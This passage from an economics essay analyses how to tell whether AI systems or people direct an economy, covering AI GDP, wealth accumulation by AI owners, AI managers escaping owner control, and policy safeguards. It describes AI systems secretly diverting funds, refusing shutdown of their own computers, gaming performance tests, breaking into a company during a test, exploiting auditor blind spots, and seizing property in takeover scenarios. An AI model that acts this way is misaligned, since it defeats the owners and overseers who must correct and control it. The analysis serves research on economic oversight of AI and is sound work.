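The savers and the beneficiaries both consume 5 percent and own 100 percent, so only the redirection test distinguishes them. The savers can direct spending, while the beneficiaries have legal title and receive a yearly letter. If a court ordered the fund to pay and it complied, people would have had control all along, though they needed a lawsuit to use it. The test therefore has to count control that people can exercise through ordinary effort, such as a sale, a vote or a court case.

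In another country, a foundation owns most of the machines, and its late founder's deed requires it to build telescopes forever. The human trustees would rather build hospitals, but the deed forbids it. The ownership test is inconclusive because the machines belong to a legal body with no living owner. Resources could be redirected only if the legislature changed the law on foundations, so the economy fails the redirection test even though no AI system decides anything. To call an economy machine-directed, one must also show that AI systems are preventing people from redirecting it. If an AI system replaced the trustees and nobody could overrule it, the country would still get telescopes, but the system would be a spender in its own right, like Maria's delegate after her death.

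Redirecting an economy can require people in more than one country to change their minds, as in an arms race. Suppose two governments each put most of their country's output into automated weapons factories, although citizens on both sides want houses and each government would stop if the other did. People consume little, though the exact figure depends on accounting, because a warship counts as investment and a sailor's pay as government consumption. Either country would risk defeat by switching to houses alone, but both could switch together by signing a treaty. This is a failure of cooperation between people, and the economy remains human-directed as long as the factories would obey the treaty.

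The hardest case is an AI owner that cares about people. Suppose one system owns everything and has two goals, improving human welfare and proving theorems. It spends 60 percent of output on goods for people and 40 percent on computers that prove theorems. It will build trains instead of cars if people prefer them, but it will refuse to turn off the computers. Whether it makes cigarettes for people who want them depends on whether it cares about what people want or about what it thinks is good for them.

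| Case | Share people consume | Human ownership share | Would resources move? | Who directs most output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outgrow consumer goods | 43% or falling, depending on prices | 100% | Yes | People |
| Owners save 95% of income | 5% | 100% | Yes | People |
| AI-run fund never pays | 5% | 100% | No | The AI system |
| Foundation with a dead founder | Low | Unclear | Only if the law changes | The founder's instructions |
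| Arms race | Low | 100% | Yes, if both countries agree | People who cannot cooperate |
| AI owner that values human welfare | 60% | 0% | Within the 60% | People, while the AI system permits it |

Consumption share would misclassify the savers, who direct their economy but consume little of its output, and ownership share would misclassify the fund, which people largely own but do not direct. The redirection test classifies both correctly. It also gives a usable answer in the other cases once one specifies who changes their mind and how much output they want to move.

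One might object that the test wins by definition, since it only restates what "human-directed" means. That is largely true. The cases show that the two easier measures cannot stand in for it, even together. With the generous AI owner, the definition itself becomes strained. People get most of what they ask for, but only because the owner happens to want them to have it, and they could do nothing if its goals changed. The ownership test is useful here as a warning. (How the human ownership share might fall over time is a separate question.)

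### Why redirection is hard to observe

In February 1942, American car makers stopped producing civilian cars, and their factories spent the rest of the war making trucks, tanks and aircraft. That was good evidence that the government could redirect industry. But what a whole society wants rarely changes that much. In most years it stays roughly the same, and an economy that responds to what people want then looks much like one that does not.

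Even an economy that follows its owners' decisions takes time to change. Suppose all 100 machines are builders, and their owners decide that every new machine should bake bread. Assume for simplicity that the builders keep making 40 new machines a year for every 100 builders. After two years there would be 72 bakers and 81 builders, but an observer who checked after a month would find almost nothing but builders. Orders for new machines would show the change much sooner than the mix of existing machines.

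An AI system's willingness to grant a small request is also weak evidence that it would grant a large one. The AI-run fund might pay anyone who asked for 1 percent of their savings and nobody who asked for half. A refusal would not prove that the AI has its own goals, since an ordinary bank could not repay all its depositors on the same day either. Investigators would have to find out whether the money was tied up or the manager was unwilling to release it.

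People may also want things because AI systems persuaded them to. Korinek notes that software already influences what people read, buy, like, vote for and think. If AI systems persuaded everyone to want more data centres, resources would follow people's wishes, and the economy would always pass the redirection test. The test could instead use what people would want without the persuasion, but that would add a second hypothetical to it.

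### When investment stands for future consumption

There is a well-known argument that a nation's accounts do contain information about what people will eventually get. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that, under certain conditions, net national product measures future consumption as well as present output. Net national product is consumption plus net investment:

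*Y* = *C* + *pI*

Here *I* is the number of machines added after replacing worn-out ones, and *p* is the price of a machine in consumer goods. Weitzman's result is that

*Y* = ρ × (present value of all future consumption)

where ρ is the interest rate. A saver with 1,000 in the bank at 5 percent interest can spend 50 a year forever. She might spend 30 now and more later, but her plan would still be worth the same as a steady 50. Net product plays the role of the 50 for a whole country. Weitzman (1997) called this level the economy's "sustainability", meaning the constant consumption that would be worth as much as the consumption the economy will actually deliver.

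The result holds for the economy with 100 machines. In the first year, consumption is 100 and the economy adds 30 machines worth 100 in total, so net product is 100 + 100 = 200. The owner of a machine earns 40 percent a year in machines, but a machine's value measured in consumer goods falls 20 percent a year, which leaves a return of 20 percent. Consumption grows at 10 percent a year. Discounted at 20 percent, it has a present value of 100 / (0.20 − 0.10) = 1,000, and 20 percent of 1,000 is 200, which equals net product.

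The "sustainable" figure is not the highest constant level of consumption an economy could achieve, as Weitzman and Löfgren (1997) point out in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*. If the owners of the 100 machines only replaced those that wore out, they could use 80 machines instead of 20 to make consumer goods. Consumption would then be 159 a year rather than 200, because each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers.

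Weitzman and Löfgren explain the result with an imaginary economy that produces only jelly. People can eat the jelly or add it to the capital stock, which makes more jelly. They could stop adding to the stock today and eat the whole net product every year, so net product is a level of consumption they could sustain. The paper proves that the same equation holds for many kinds of capital, provided that markets are competitive, there is one kind of consumption good, its rate of return is constant and technology does not improve over time.

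The paper treats the assumption about technology as by far the most restrictive. Using rough American figures, it estimates that allowing for technical progress would put sustainable consumption about 41 percent above net product. In an ordinary economy, then, net product probably understates the consumption people can sustain.

In an economy whose investment never reaches people, the error goes the other way. The derivation in Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, shows where. Each year, net product rises by the interest on whatever people did not consume:

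change in *Y* = ρ × (*Y* − *C*)

Weitzman's result follows from this equation only if we assume that the present value of net product approaches zero in the very distant future. That assumption is usually reasonable when savers are human, because they would have no reason to let their wealth grow at the full rate of interest forever and never spend it.

An AI-run fund could keep growing without raising human consumption. Suppose net product is 120, people consume 100, and the fund invests the other 20 at a 5 percent return. If the fund reinvests all its returns and pays nobody, consumption stays at 100.

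| Year | Net product | What people consume | Net product that never reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| 50 | 329 | 100 | 229 |

Weitzman's rule would put sustainable consumption at 120 in the first year and 329 in the fiftieth, but the correct figure is 100 in every year. The gap of 229 in the fiftieth year has a present value of 20 in the first year, the same as the original investment, so waiting longer does not shrink the gap in present-value terms.

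Prices are the other weak point. Weitzman's equation values a machine by the consumption it will eventually make possible. If people knew that the fund would never pay out, they would pay nothing for its machines, and the net product that mattered to them would be 100. But AI buyers might still pay 3.33 for a machine they wanted for something else, and the national accounts would record that price.

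The equation might hold again if *C* included whatever the AI systems used for their own ends. Net product would then be a forecast of human and machine consumption together. Whether the machines' consumption has any value is a moral question. For human consumption alone, net product is a good guide to the future only if someone will eventually direct the machines to serve people. The accounts cannot show whether that will happen, because they record only the past.

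### AI GDP

Standard accounts also split AI across many industries, such as cloud computing and software publishing. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead treat American AI as if it were a separate island country that contains all the data centres and research laboratories. Everything else, including the workers and the power stations, is on the mainland. The island's GDP, called AI GDP, is the value of its final products minus its imports.

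The island exports AI services, such as chatbot answers, and invests in training new models. It imports electricity, human labour, chips and data centres from the mainland. The chips and data centres are added as investment and subtracted as imports, so they cancel out.

| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training and research | 109.58 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.38 |
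| Less data-centre labour | −0.38 |
| Less electricity | −11.90 |
| Less labour for AI services | −10.96 |
| AI GDP | 250.72 |

AI GDP grew from $41.93 billion in 2023 to $102.49 billion in 2024, an increase of about 145 percent, and grew at about the same rate the next year. The total is about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year.

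Most of the components are estimates built on a single number. Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity data centres use, convert these into hours of chip use and multiply by rental prices. That gives $219.17 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that half goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users). This split rests on anecdotes, because companies publish very little about it. They set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference, and labour for those services at a tenth of it. A second estimate, from chip sales, roughly agrees with the one from electricity after adjusting for its worldwide coverage.

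The quality adjustment depends on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The price of text from the cheapest model that reaches a given score fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by only about 94 percent, and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold, so inference output grew about 39-fold. Training output grew only about ninefold, which matches the growth implied by the components in Conversable Economist's summary, so that figure covers training alone. The much faster growth of inference explains how the total could exceed 2,000 percent.

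Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value. People use powerful models for simple jobs, and a model that scores twice as well may not be twice as useful to a lawyer. Conversable Economist likewise warns that beyond some point, extra speed and power may matter less and less to users. The index would value AI output in 2025 at $31 trillion at 2023 prices, roughly the size of the whole American economy, and nobody would have paid that much for it. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that even if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final goods, it would have added only about 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

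The method also works only if AI companies' profit margins stay roughly constant, because it combines an estimate of costs with an index of selling prices. Korinek and McKelvey think constant margins are consistent with the limited evidence, but they cannot rule out that margins are shrinking. If companies have been accepting lower margins to cut prices, AI GDP has grown more slowly than estimated.

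### Machine prices and human prices

The gap between 145 and 2,600 percent comes from the choice of prices. The economy with 100 machines has the same kind of gap. Its output is worth 233 units of consumer goods in the first year and 634 in the tenth, so someone who buys meals sees growth of 10 percent a year. The same output could buy 70 machines in the first year and about 1,400 in the tenth, so someone who wanted only machines would see growth of 30 percent a year.

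The general reason, which Korinek gave in 2018, is that the goods people buy take more human labour to produce than the goods machines use, so the prices of the goods machines use fall faster. Growth and interest rates are therefore both higher when measured in those goods than in consumer goods. In the example, a machine earns its owner 40 percent a year measured in machines and 20 percent measured in consumer goods.

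AI GDP shows the same effect on a larger scale. A company that spends all its income on AI services can buy vastly more of them each year, but a household needs other things, such as housing. If consumer prices rise by 3 percent a year, an income that grows by 145 percent in dollars can buy about 138 percent more consumer goods and services. *Productivity versus welfare* (2002), a Bank of England working paper, argues for a similar distinction in ordinary national accounts, with GDP used to measure output and net product, adjusted for consumer prices, used to measure welfare.

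This rapid growth is not evidence that machines direct the economy today. AI GDP classifies output by whether computers or brains produce it, not by whom it serves. The island's customers are people and their firms, who can cancel their subscriptions. Its training runs depend on investors who expect to earn money from later customers. Although the island has its own accounts, people own its data centres.

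If the island began to keep most of its output for itself, exports of AI services would shrink as a share of its final products, while training and other internal uses would grow. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that exports make up 60 percent in all three years, but this is because they assume an even split in computing and a fixed markup. Their estimate would have stayed at 60 percent even if the real share had fallen sharply.

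A sudden jump in ordinary GDP would not show who directs the economy either. Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI prices may stop falling so fast once AI systems compete mainly with human workers instead of older AI systems. Growth that falling prices now hide could then appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly. This could happen whether the AI systems were tools, delegates or spenders in their own right.

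### What statistics would have to record

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, call on statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI now. A satellite account is a set of extra tables that follows one part of the economy without changing the main figures. To detect a shift from human to machine direction, such tables would have to include information that the island's accounts leave out:

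- Who buys AI services, with separate figures for households, firms that people run, firms that AI systems run and AI developers' own use.
- How much computing actually goes to training and how much to customers, and what margins the sellers earn.
- What share of business spending AI systems decide without a person's approval, and how often people reverse those decisions.
- How much money people ask to withdraw from AI-run funds, how much they receive and how long it takes.
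- What shares in automated firms sell for, compared with the cost of replacing the firms' machines. Shares in a fund that never pays should become very cheap once investors notice.
- How many companies have no human members or directors, and what they own.
- What happens to the prices of goods that people buy and of goods that machines use, so that anyone can calculate growth both ways.

Some of this would take years to set up. Statisticians began counting research as investment only decades after it was first proposed, and Korinek and McKelvey suspect that there will be less time to adapt to AI.

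Even complete tables would describe only what people have asked for so far. Governments could learn more from drills. For example, a government could order an AI-run firm to hand over a tenth of its capacity for a month, then record how much the firm released and how quickly. A successful drill would be evidence of control, but weaker evidence that the firm would hand over half its capacity or obey an order that the system had reason to think was permanent.

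## How people could lose command of spending

People command nearly all spending today, so a drill like that would fail only if they had lost this power by then. There are good reasons to think they would keep it.

Because people put in the first money, Slate Star Codex argues, they should always be "the stockholders of last resort". An economy could have a hundred layers of AI-run funds and still belong to people. (The essay's author was not sure of this and added "is this right?" in brackets.)

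A blog post, *the autofac era*, makes a similar case about consumers. It predicts that if nobody builds artificial general intelligence within five years, machines will do much of the work, but people's purchases will still drive all economic activity. In the discussion of the post, its author argued that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, since it is the reason for all other economic activity. The author added that parts of an economy that came to serve only themselves, which we call bubbles, have collapsed before, but left open whether an economy that was one big bubble could sustain itself.

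Consumer spending could still direct an economy that has no human managers. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) starts from a result by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, that a certain kind of central planning is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking firms. The paper proposes that an AI planner should always move production in the direction that most increases the value of what people buy. Given a choice between ten more loaves at 2 each and five more haircuts at 5 each, the planner would provide the haircuts, because 25 is more than 20. Goods that firms use among themselves have a price of zero in this target, so the planner would build a robot only if it led to more loaves or haircuts. The proposal gives designers a target, but it does not ensure that an economy stays on that target once it is running.

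These arguments show that people start out in command of spending and do not want to give up that command, but they could lose it without anyone automating consumption. It would be enough for owners to let AI systems decide what to do with the money they do not spend on consumption, which is most of their money in a fast-growing economy. Korinek lists several ways AI systems could gain resources. They could legally start with some wealth of their own and add to it by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also take resources illegally, by outwitting people or using force.

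### Owners who save more than people do

Suppose AI systems own some wealth, directly or through companies with no human members, and reinvest everything they earn. People earn a return *r* and spend a share *c* of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. AI owners earn *r* + *a*, where *a* is any advantage they have as investors, and their wealth grows at that rate. The ratio of human to AI-held wealth therefore shrinks at the rate

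(*r* + *a*) − (*r* − *c*) = *c* + *a*

The general return *r* cancels out, so a boom that raises everyone's returns equally does not change people's share of wealth. If people start with 99 percent of all wealth, a ratio of 99 to 1, the two sides will hold equal wealth after ln(99) / (*c* + *a*) years. The table assumes that people earn 5 percent and spend 3 percent of their wealth a year.

| Return advantage of AI owners | Equal shares after | People own 1% after | Human wealth when shares are equal (start = 1) |
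|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 years | 306 years | 21 |
| 1 point | 115 years | 230 years | 10 |
| 5 points | 57 years | 115 years | 3 |

People get richer in every row. With a five-point disadvantage, they own only 1 percent of everything after 115 years, but they are ten times as rich as when they started. A falling share makes people poorer only if something else also happens, such as machines bidding up the price of scarce land and energy. But as their share falls, people lose the power to decide what most of the economy is for.

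If people own everything at the start, the ratio of their wealth to AI wealth is infinite, and no amount of spending reduces it, because AI systems with no wealth have nothing to reinvest. AI systems must therefore own something before their share can grow, though the initial amount matters less than one might expect. If AI owners started with a millionth of all wealth instead of a hundredth, they would take about 460 years to reach an equal share without a return advantage, and 173 years with an advantage of five percentage points.

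AI systems could receive their first stake as a gift, like the philanthropist's automated charity, or build it by steadily diverting small amounts, as Maria's warehouse system did when it put 2 percent of revenue into computers she knew nothing about. Over time, small diversions can matter as much as a large gift. Suppose humans owned all wealth at the start, and AI managers everywhere kept 0.1 percent of their owners' wealth each year and reinvested it. AI systems would hold half of all wealth after about 112 years, or 54 years with a five-point advantage.

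This arithmetic depends on how much people spend. Three percent of an enormous fortune is a lot of consumption, and people might not want that much. A Slate Star Codex post describes a future economy so large that its few billion customers order glacier water from Pluto. If people instead kept their consumption at its initial level forever, then with equal returns their share would fall from 99 percent to about 97.5 percent and stay there, because their spending would become tiny relative to their wealth. People can thus keep command of an economy by letting their consumption fall far behind it. Growth that looks decoupled from human consumption in the national accounts might be necessary for people to keep directing the economy.

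Thrift helps people less if AI owners earn higher returns. With a five-point advantage, shares would still become equal after about 74 years even if people's consumption never rose. But it is not obvious why such an advantage would last. People could hire the AI investors that beat human ones, and competition between those investors should keep fees low. The gap would persist if the best systems worked only for themselves or charged fees equal to their whole advantage.

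The idea that thrifty owners displace spendthrifts is much older than AI. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people cared more about the future than others, the more patient people would end up with all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In a simple example, most owners discount the future by 4 percent a year and one owner discounts it by 1 percent. When the return on capital falls below 4 percent, most owners would rather spend their wealth than add to it. The patient owner keeps saving until the return reaches 1 percent, and by then the others have only their wages.

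Becker's model has a fixed workforce, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. If machines can make more machines without workers, the return need not fall, but the most patient owners still end up with nearly everything. In Ramsey's growth formula with η equal to 1, someone who lives off her wealth and discounts the future by 3 percent a year spends 3 percent of it a year. The first row of the table therefore compares people who have a discount rate of 3 percent with AI owners who have a discount rate of zero.

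In Becker's result, the impatient keep their wages, but this would help them little if machines had driven wages close to zero. The most patient owner could be human. A family or a pension fund that reinvested everything would keep pace with any AI owner that earned the same return, though its members would have to keep resisting the temptation to spend.

In one of the scenarios that Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI systems manage their own income but respect human property. People and machines both accumulate capital. The human economy carries on much as before, and may even become more equal, but its share of the whole gradually vanishes. They note that it makes no difference to the remaining human economy whether foreigners or AI systems own the rest.

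### Managers who stop answering to owners

People could also keep all the wealth and still lose command of how it is spent, like the beneficiaries of the fund that never pays. Ownership and control are already separate in ordinary companies. According to Marks (1999), a law professor, shareholders of public corporations have little or no direct control over management, generally because there are so many of them. Suppose a better manager would add $10 million to a company's value. Someone who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would gain $1,000, so she would not spend $50,000 to find out whether the current manager is good.

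Marks lists several things that discipline managers anyway, including bankruptcy, hostile takeovers, lawsuits, bonuses and pressure from large investors. These would work unevenly on AI managers. A bonus has no effect on a system whose goals do not include money. Bankruptcy removes firms that lose money, but a fund that grows every year and never pays out does not go bankrupt. A takeover could still work well because the buyer could replace the software, provided that the buyer answers to people and the old software does not block the new owner's access.

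Owners would have strong reasons to delegate despite the risk. RAND estimates that autonomous AI would add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and sees this as an incentive to build such systems. At the average growth rates in its simulations, an economy that let AI systems act on their own would be about twice as large after 20 years as one that used them only as tools.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-wrote the ARCHES survey, has described where these decisions could lead in a story he calls the production web. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can do most of their work. The companies that involve the fewest people in decisions close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and energy. Their objectives amount to producing as much as possible. By the time people agree that the companies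 are doing harm, society depends on them for too many basic needs to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

In Critch's story, each board that automates is responding sensibly to competitors, even if all the boards would prefer that nobody automated, and no system has to plot against anyone. Programs that respond to each other can produce results that no owner wants. Slate Star Codex gives the example of two pricing algorithms that raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million, which was harmless because nobody had to buy it. The long delay is the doubtful step in the story, because shareholders would have years to sell, sue or vote for new rules. The story works only if they don't notice the problem or can't agree on what to do about it.

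*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why people might not respond in time. It distinguishes the explicit influence people have on large institutions, through votes and purchases, from the implicit influence they have because institutions need them to function. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. That reason would disappear if AI systems could do the work, the fighting and the governing. The paper argues that losses of influence would reinforce each other, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. People's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even if no AI system deliberately sought power.

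As a rough comparison, some governments that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens treat them badly. But Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend. Both had working democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Governments thus serve people partly because they depend on them, but good laws and habits can apparently make up for some loss of that dependence, at least while people still run the government.

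*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism seems fair, because people who lost their jobs and savings would still have votes for some time and could use them to tax AI companies or halt construction. The assumption is more plausible if most people are getting richer, since voters rarely rebel against rising incomes. In the table above, human wealth keeps rising while the human share shrinks.

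The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, goes further and argues that competition would select for firms that stop serving people. He imagines very advanced AI in an economy where governments barely interfere with markets. The programmers in his thought experiment have solved the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals they intend, so the trouble does not come from faulty software. Firms that grow fastest come to dominate, and growth depends on the earnings they retain:

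retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear − taxes

Firms can grow faster by paying less in wages, taxes and payments to owners. Wages fall to what a worker needs to survive, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Firms negotiate taxes down. Pueyo argues that firms that pay household owners would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owners or belong to other firms, since dividends from one firm to another cancel out for firms as a whole. Almost all demand would then come from firms' own investment. He writes that this investment would serve no purpose and would persist only because the fastest-growing firms survive.

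Suppose two trucking companies each earn 10 percent a year on their capital. One pays 3 of those 10 points to its owners, who spend the money, and the other has no owners and keeps everything. If they start at the same size, the second is about four times as large after 50 years and 16 times as large after a century. The saving contest between owners therefore also occurs between firms.

By the same arithmetic, the first company would grow just as fast if its owners used their dividends to buy new shares. The ownerless company would also need funding for its first trucks, and investors do not fund companies that can never pay them. For generations, businesses owned by foundations have had the advantage Pueyo describes, yet companies with ordinary shareholders still far outnumber them. However, the foundations' human trustees may have given away or wasted money they could have reinvested,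 and an AI manager might do neither.

Pueyo also compares people who live off such firms to parasites, which take resources from organisms that process more information than they do. Parasites usually die in large numbers and survive as a species by multiplying quickly, which rich humans could not do. He therefore expects payments to people to be unstable under competition. Taxes are a counterexample. For centuries, governments have taken large sums from fiercely competing firms, which survive because their rivals pay too. A payment to people is unstable only if some firms can escape it, for instance by moving abroad. Pueyo is aware of this and blames globalisation for making it hard to take power back from markets.

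### Could owners use AI to watch their managers?

The most promising reply to these scenarios is that owners would also have capable AI. Maria cannot check a thousand purchases a day, but she could use a second system to check them and a third to check the second. Shareholders with tiny stakes, who now find it too expensive to investigate a manager, could share an AI auditor for a few cents each. On this view, AI would narrow the gap Marks describes between owning and deciding.

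How much this helps depends on whether the auditors make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor misses 10 percent of thefts. If their mistakes are independent, two auditors together miss 1 percent and three miss 0.1 percent. But if they all learned from similar data and share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of thefts, Maria could hire a hundred auditors and they would still miss at least 5 percent. A manager that learned where the blind spot was would steal only there, and the auditors would miss all of its thefts.

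At some point a person has to judge whether the auditors are right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this human checking is the real bottleneck, because its cost falls more slowly than the cost of automating work. As a result, the gap between what AI agents do and what people can afford to verify widens.

Random checks can close part of the gap. If an AI manager diverts money in 5 percent of its 100,000 daily decisions, Maria has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case by examining 60 of them. If it instead transfers a whole warehouse in a single decision, the same 60 checks have a 0.06 percent chance of finding it. Random audits therefore work best against frequent diversions, provided that Maria can recognise a bad decision. Large transfers need a different rule, such as requiring a human signature.

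Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether prices could restrain AI managers as well. In his model, each firm's AI agent divides its computing between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its score on the task. It diverts computing until

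*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful computing) = score from one more unit of diversion

where *m* is the fraction of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The more computing the agents divert, the likelier the disaster, which would hurt all firms but leave the agents' scores unchanged.

Suppose that output is the square root of the product of useful computing and labour, and that agents divert 19 of every 100 units of computing. Firms have less computing for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful computing about 11 percent more profitable, which discourages the agents from diverting more, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

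The risk of disaster has the opposite effect, making useful work less rewarding. Suppose a disaster would destroy half of output. If the diversion raises its probability from 2 to 10 percent, *m*, the expected share of output that survives, falls from 0.99 to 0.95, and useful work is still about 7 percent more rewarding than before. If the probability rises to 40 percent instead, *m* falls to 0.80 and useful work becomes about 10 percent less rewarding than before, so diversion encourages more diversion. Pinter shows that the same economy can settle into either a state with little diversion and high human consumption or one with a lot of diversion and low consumption.

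In the simplest version of the model, this market discipline depends on human labour. If machines did all the work and doubling the computing always doubled output, diverting some computing would not make the rest more valuable. Another scarce input, such as land, might have the same effect as labour. But the market seems likely to restrain AI managers least when people have stopped working and depend most on their property.

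In an extension of the model, owners can pay to verify what their agents do. If all firms do this at once, useful computing increases and wages rise, which lowers the profit from useful work and undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that simply spending more on verification does not necessarily make people better off, but that they can gain if firms shift some money from buying AI capacity to checking the capacity they have.

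To estimate the size of the problem today, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their bad scenarios imply much larger losses. He presents this as exploratory, and AI models' opinions about how much AI agents cheat are weak evidence. The agents in Pinter's model also chase scores instead of accumulating wealth, so people still own the firms even in its bad outcome.

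### Fraud and force

AI systems could also take resources without buying them or being given them. They could falsify accounts, impersonate officials, break into payment systems or, with enough robots, occupy a factory. Korinek gives the example of computer viruses, which already use other people's machines without owning anything. Pinter mentions a more recent case, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI agents broke into the company in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, which suggests that a system can take what belongs to others even when its aim is limited.

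AI systems could seize people's property after a long period of growth. Early on, they would depend on people to run power stations and repair machines, so openly turning against them would be self-defeating. Growth removes that dependence by adding robots that can do the repairs. Growiec and colleagues describe a sequence in which a human economy and a machine economy first grow side by side on a finite planet, then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The machines then stop respecting human property and take all physical capital, leaving people with whatever income the machines choose to give them, possibly none.

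An AI system with few machines but great skill at hacking or deception might instead take control of existing companies and governments first and expand afterwards. It would have a reason to hurry if it expected people to improve their defences or replace it with a newer model. It would still need human workers for some years, though they might not know whom they worked for. People would get no warning of such a takeover from statistics on growth and ownership.

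AI systems have less to gain from seizing human property as the human share of capital shrinks. Suppose they are sure to win a fight that would destroy a tenth of all capital. If people own half of the capital, the AI systems end up with 90 percent of the original total instead of 50. If people own 1 percent, the AI systems end up with 90 percent instead of 99, so fighting makes them poorer. People with a small share might therefore be safer than people with a large one, unless they hold something the AI systems badly need or could still interfere with the systems' plans.

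In the discussion of *the autofac era*, a critic argued that unproductive people are fed only while they pose a threat, and that AI weapons would end that threat. The post's author thought people would probably remain enough of a threat to prevent this, and the two agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. Some historical evidence supports the critic, but people also protect many who cannot threaten them, such as small children, because they care about them or because the law requires it. AI systems might follow property law out of self-interest, because they need it to deal with each other. If many AI systems hold property under the same rules, each may fear that taking people's land would make its own land less secure. This protection would last only until the AI systems found a rule that secured their own property but not people's.

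### Safeguards and their weak points

A government could forbid AI systems to own anything. This would block the saving route completely, because AI systems with no wealth cannot become richer than people, however much people spend. But it would not affect an AI-run fund that belongs to people on paper. Growiec and colleagues point out that AI systems could also break the law, or operate through human "puppets" who own things in name only. Slate Star Codex describes a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest its programmer, but they could not stop the app without arresting every driver and passenger.

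Another option, suggested by Korinek, is to give people restricted rights to resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land or energy. People could live on reserved land or collect rent from machines that use it. The restrictions matter because people who could sell their land might sell it to a more patient owner and spend the money, leaving their children with neither. But people who cannot sell also cannot move their wealth into something better if the land loses its value. And the more the machines need the reserved resource, the more they would gain by seizing it.

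Korinek also proposes a guaranteed income large enough to live on. Growiec and colleagues examine the best-known version, a universal basic income, in which everyone receives the same regular payment. An equal payment leaves the gaps between people's incomes as wide as before, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. A fixed payment would soon become trivial in a growing economy. If the payment rose with capital income, capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. They could also move their capital abroad unless countries coordinated.

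Growiec and colleagues think a tax on the use of AI software could help fund such a payment at first. In their analysis, however, software eventually becomes so abundant that it earns almost none of the economy's income. The income goes instead to the chips, robots and other equipment that the software needs, so a tax would have to fall on income from that equipment.

A guaranteed income lets people buy groceries but gives them no say over the machines. Public ownership of capital could provide both. Imas cites Alaska and the United Arab Emirates as places that already have public investment funds. Growiec and colleagues describe a kind of scheme they call universal basic capital. In one version, large firms would transfer part of their shares to a fund that belonged equally to everyone. Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell their portions, since a few buyers would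 otherwise soon own most of them. A share in the capital stock grows automatically as the stock grows, unlike a fixed payment.

The saving contest shows how much the difference between income and capital could matter. Suppose a government taxes AI-owned wealth at a rate *t* each year. If it invests the money for people, who spend a share *c* of all their wealth as before, the human ownership share settles at

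*t* / (*c* + *a*)

as long as *t* is smaller than *c* + *a*. With 3 percent spending and a five-point return advantage for AI owners, a 1 percent tax would leave people with 12.5 percent of all wealth in the long run, and a 4 percent tax would leave them with half. If the government instead paid out the 1 percent as income and people spent it all, their share would still fall towards zero. The shares would be equal after 66 years instead of 57.

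Public ownership still has the problem of delegation. Somebody has to manage the fund, and a fund that holds shares in every company is too complicated for most citizens to follow. If an AI system managed it and found reasons not to pay, everyone would be in the position of the beneficiaries who get a yearly letter. Regular payouts would help, because people notice when money does not arrive. A choice of several managers would also help, if people could really move their portions between them.

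Some proposals would limit delegation itself. Korinek's list includes steering technological progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) favours AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own. It would also treat AI as a commons, a resource that people manage together, and cap the use of natural resources. Limiting delegation addresses the cause of the problem more directly than a payment does. But by RAND's estimates it would mean giving up a lot of growth, and a country that kept to the limits might fall behind its neighbours.

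In Pinter's example with two industries, a small tax on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to one industry and worse off if it applies to the other. More AI in one industry can make the second industry's product scarcer and more valuable, which gives agents in that second industry more reason to do useful work. A government would therefore need to know which industry to tax.

Pueyo doubts that any set of minimum rules would be enough if competition kept rewarding firms that got around them. He would change what competition rewards, for example by directing customers towards firms that pay good wages and use few resources. Among other tools, he recommends a published scorecard of each firm's social and environmental record, ideally checked by independent auditors. The scorecard depends on customers being people, or at least caring about the same things as people do, so it would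 have little effect on a steel firm that sells only to a robot firm.

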